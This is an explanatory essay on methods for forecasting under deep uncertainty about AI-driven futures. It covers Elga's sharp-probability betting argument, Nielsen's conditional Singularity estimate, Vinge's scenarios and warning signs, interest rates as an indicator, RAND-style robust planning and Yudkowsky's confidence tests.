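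Some predictable movement in an estimate is fine. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a person puts the risk from AI at 42% and has an 80% chance of becoming more worried when she sees GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Her estimate is consistent if an impressive GPT-6 would raise it to 50% and a disappointing one would lower it to 10%, because the weighted average is 42%. An estimate can also be likely to fall, as in an example from a reader. If you think AI has a 1% chance of destroying humanity each year until 2050 and no chance after that, your estimate of the risk will fall each year that the disaster doesn't happen.

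Another reader worked out a limit on how much a forecaster's estimate should waver. If your estimate is 20%, the chance that it will rise to 30% is at most 2/3, and the chance that it will then fall back to 20% is at most 7/8. The chance that it will rise and fall like this ten times in a row is less than half a percent. Someone whose estimate swings back and forth with the headlines is probably overreacting to them.

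Following the rule doesn't show that 10% was a sensible starting estimate, because someone who never changes her mind also follows it.

### Toothpaste, a jellyfish and ten dollars

The forecaster still has an answer of 16% to 36%, and she may see no reason to narrow it. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates the appeal of such ranges with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is the next item to be toothpaste? You have no statistics about bags like this, and no symmetry that would let you use the principle of indifference. A faster computer wouldn't help, because you lack evidence. Many philosophers conclude that a rational person should have an imprecise probability here, such as 10% to 80%. Unlike a single figure such as 45%, a range also shows how weak the evidence is.

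Elga thinks this is a mistake, because of how such a person might bet. Here is his argument with amounts that fit the 2045 forecast. Someone tells the forecaster that he will offer her two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A: she loses $70 if growth exceeds 10%, and wins $30 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: she wins $80 if growth exceeds 10%, and loses $20 if it doesn't.

If she takes both, she gains $10 whatever happens. Bet A is worth taking if the chance of such growth is below 30%, and bet B if it is above 20%. Anyone with a single probability will take at least one of them, because every number is either below 30% or above 20%. But the forecaster's range includes numbers for which A is a bad bet and others for which B is. Many of the rules philosophers have proposed for imprecise probabilities would let her refuse A and then B, and so turn down a certain $10.

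She could avoid this by always betting as if her probability were the middle of her range, 26%. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If her evidence is too thin to support a probability of exactly 26%, it seems odd for the same evidence to support paying exactly $26 for a ticket that is worth $100 if growth exceeds 10%. In a later correction, Elga credits Moss with an example in which someone who follows the midpoint rule bets in a way that no rational person with a precise probability would.

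Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that a person with imprecise probabilities can make a reasonable series of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga's case falls short. One way out is to decide about both bets together. The forecaster knows in advance that taking both is better than refusing both in every possible future, so she can rule out refusing both before the first offer and stick to that. Elga would say she has to do this to be rational, but she can do it without giving up her range of probabilities.

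The dispute matters to people who worry about DiGiovanni's argument that unforeseen effects leave altruists without guidance, because that argument relies on ranges of probabilities. The person who shared Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts its conclusion and so isn't concerned. That seems too quick, because Elga allows that two rational people with the same evidence could settle on different exact numbers. A forecaster who has to pick an exact number could pick 20% and her neighbour 33%, without either having learned anything about 2045.

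### If this, then that

A conditional forecast sets aside one unknown by assuming an answer to it. Two people who disagree about whether machines will be able to do nearly every job by 2040 might still agree that rapid growth is likely if machines can. Each person can then multiply the probability of rapid growth under that assumption by their own probability that the assumption is true, which gives an unconditional forecast that both will happen.

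Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, applies this to Vinge's idea. Let A be the creation of computers with at least human intelligence within 100 years, B their rapid improvement of themselves to far beyond human level, and C the transformation of the world that follows. Since C requires B and B requires A,

*p*(C) = *p*(C|B) × *p*(B|A) × *p*(A)

where *p*(B|A) means the probability of B if A happens. Nielsen doesn't argue for particular figures, only for the ranges he considers reasonable. He allows 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two steps and 0.2 to 0.9 for the last. Someone who gave human-level AI a 1% chance, he thinks, would need a deep insight into how thought works that nobody yet has. Multiplying the ranges gives a chance of between 0.2% and just over 70% for the Singularity. With more moderate figures it is roughly 1% to 50%.

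This leaves room for almost any opinion except firm dismissal or near certainty. A commenter pointed out that the result still depends on how many steps one names. For instance, one could add a step between B and C, that these minds take any interest in the physical world. If each half of the divided step gets 0.2 to 0.9, the range for the whole step drops from 0.2–0.9 to 0.04–0.81, although nothing about the world has changed. Nielsen answered that the two halves have to multiply to the original figure, so adding a step makes no difference. He was right about the mathematics, but the commenter had noticed that people tend to give every step a cautious-looking figure.

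When a forecast has many steps, setting each step's probability too low produces a very large error. Ten steps at 80% each have an 11% chance of all happening, while ten at 95% have a 60% chance. People easily set the later steps too low because they forget that each one assumes the earlier ones have already happened. For example, once a cheap machine can do any job, companies are much more likely to build enough machines to replace most workers than it may seem in 2026.

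A chain also leaves out other ways to reach the same outcome. Another of Nielsen's readers noted that programs of merely human intelligence could transform the economy without any of B, because people could copy them and run them faster. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky quotes a passage about lawyers, who avoid telling a jury that the defendant killed for money, or from jealousy, or out of revenge, because listing alternatives sounds weak, even though each extra motive makes it more likely that he did it. If rapid growth could happen in three independent ways, each with a 20% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

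A forecaster can guard against both errors by using few steps, looking for other routes to the outcome, and checking whether the result roughly agrees with a direct estimate.

### Signs to watch for

A scenario describes one way things might go, usually without a probability. Vinge thought his conflicting scenarios could show people what symptoms to look for.

Vinge began one of his scenarios by supposing that it is 2050, the Singularity hasn't happened, and someone has to explain why it was obvious all along that it couldn't. His explanation was what he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law: the most that software can do grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If that were so, each thousandfold increase in hardware power would add the same modest amount to what software can do. People would keep trying to build very large systems, and the systems would keep failing.

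Repeated failures of large software projects would therefore be only a weak sign of this scenario, since Vinge expected some such disasters even on the way to the Singularity. He suggested a better sign, the way programmers work. If they went on designing software step by step like engineers, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they began to get results from powerful hardware by less predictable methods that resembled biology, the Singularity was more likely. Developers now train AI systems without writing out the rules the systems follow, which looks a lot like his second case. Another sign he mentioned was lasting unemployment caused by technology, as distinct from jobs moving to new industries.

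How much a sign matters depends on how much more often it appears in one future than in another. Suppose the forecaster thinks that lasting technological unemployment has an 80% chance of appearing by 2035 if rapid growth is coming, and a 20% chance if continuation is. Her weights for the two are 20 and 50. If the sign appears, they become

20 × 0.8 = 16 and 50 × 0.2 = 10

so continuation goes from a 5 to 2 favourite to an 8 to 5 outsider. The catch-all is harder to revise, because she would have to say how likely the sign is in futures she hasn't thought of. A sign that fits none of her scenarios is the best evidence that the catch-all should grow.

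A good scenario is easy to mistake for a forecast. Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future* contrasts a futurist, who charges $10,000 to tell a company what is going to happen, with a novelist, who charges $10 to say only what *could* happen. The essay adds that the exercise is useful only if it covers the whole range of possible futures. Each detail a writer adds makes a scenario more vivid but less likely to come true. If a scenario has twenty independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 1%.

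Yudkowsky tries to avoid the trap by imagining several specific futures and asking whether each is *allowed* to happen, not whether it will. He admits that the benefits are mixed, since picturing anything specific can also bias a person. The Scientific American essay has a similar rule, that what can't happen won't. Its example is that people won't travel to the stars, because of cosmic radiation and our dependence on the Earth's microbes. Those obstacles might rule out people in spaceships, but they don't rule out Hanson's seeds, which need not carry anyone with a body.

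### Rich or dead

Some quantities move the same way whether AI brings abundance or disaster. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have argued that the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) is one of them. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, or if they expect to be dead by then. In both cases they lend less, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

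A common simplified formula for the real interest rate is

*r* = ρ + γ*g* + δ

where ρ is people's impatience, *g* the yearly growth in what each of them can spend, γ how quickly extra money loses its appeal as they get richer, and δ the yearly chance that a catastrophe kills everyone. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, some invented expectations give these rates:

| What savers expect | *g* | δ | Real interest rate |
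|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| Rapid growth | 12% | 0% | 13% |
| Ordinary growth with a high risk of extinction | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| A collapse that people survive | −4% | 0% | −3% |

If long-term real interest rates stay low, investors as a group probably don't expect rapid growth or extinction soon. This is useful even to a forecaster who has no idea whether AI will be good or bad. But if rates rise, she can't tell from the rise alone whether investors expect growth or extinction.

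The last row is a problem for the argument. People who expect to be poorer but alive save more, which pushes rates down. The same goes for workers who expect machines to take their jobs while the machines' owners collect the gains, and for anyone who saves because the future looks uncertain. If some savers expect to be rich and others expect to be poor, the effects could cancel out and leave rates looking ordinary. Rates also respond to things unrelated to AI, such as government borrowing and the age of the population. And they reflect the beliefs of investors, who may be no better at forecasting the world after the Singularity than anyone else.

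### Plans for several futures

Often a forecaster needs a decision more than a probability. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes based a method for very long-range policy on this idea, and RAND, an American research institute, published it in 2003. They recommend looking for a plan that does tolerably well across many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

Suppose the forecaster advises a pension fund and scores three plans out of 100 in each future she can describe. These scores are also invented. The last column shows the most that each plan falls short of the best plan for the same future.

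| Plan | Continuation | Rapid growth | Collapse | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume continuation | 90 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Assume rapid growth | 50 | 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Spread the money and review every five years | 72 | 65 | 25 | 35 |

With her weights of 50%, 20% and 10%, the first plan has the highest expected score, at 54 points against 51.5 for the third. But if she moved ten percentage points of weight from continuation to rapid growth, the third plan would score highest. She can't defend her weights to within ten percentage points, so she shouldn't stake people's pensions on them. The third plan limits the damage if she is wrong, and the reviews let her act on signs when they appear.

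Nobody can test a plan against futures that nobody has imagined. Savings and the freedom to change course are useful in many situations, so they will probably help in some of the unimagined ones too. Like the principle of indifference, the method also depends on which futures are listed, since adding one bizarre future could change which plan has the smallest shortfall. Reviewing the plan every five years would not help after a mistake that killed everyone.

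### Three tests of confidence

Whatever method she uses, the forecaster can still be too sure of her figures. Yudkowsky describes three tests that he applies to his own predictions:

1. What do you think you know, and why do you think you know it?
2. How worried are you that you will have to write an excuse explaining why it turned out otherwise?
3. If Nature answered your clever analysis with "So what?", how indignant would you be?

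The first test requires reasons, and the forecaster might find that her 50% for continuation rests on little more than the past few decades of growth. The other two use her feelings to gauge how strongly she believes something. If she claims to be certain but is already preparing an excuse for being wrong, she isn't certain. If she isn't worried at all, she needs an argument strong enough to justify that.

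For the third test, Yudkowsky imagines waking up to read that Mars had started going round the sun in squares, or, less extremely, that banks were charging negative interest on loans. One of his readers replied that negative interest on loans had already happened briefly. So indignation shows how sure someone is, but not whether that confidence is justified.

The discussion also led to a bet. A reader predicted that somebody would build a superintelligent AI without giving any thought to making it friendly, and that the world wouldn't end. Yudkowsky offered to take $10 immediately and pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if that happened, and the reader paid. Paying in advance avoids the usual problem with bets on the end of the world, that nobody can collect afterwards. If Yudkowsky cared only about money, the bet was worth taking only if he gave the reader's prediction less than about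 a 1% chance.

### Which method for which kind of ignorance

A forecaster can lack several things at once, and may need more than one of these methods for the same question.

| What she lacks | What to use |
|---|---|
| A complete list of possibilities | A catch-all, with past surprises as a guide to its size |
| Grounds for an exact number | A range, with connected choices made together |
| The answer to one decisive question | A separate forecast for each possible answer |
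| Any idea which future is coming, but time to find out | Scenarios, with signs that separate them |
| Any idea whether the change will be good or bad | A quantity that moves the same way in both cases |
| Weights she can defend, when she has to act now | A plan that does tolerably well in every future she can describe |

The pension fund can therefore choose the third plan without settling whether the chance of growth above 10% is 16% or 36%.
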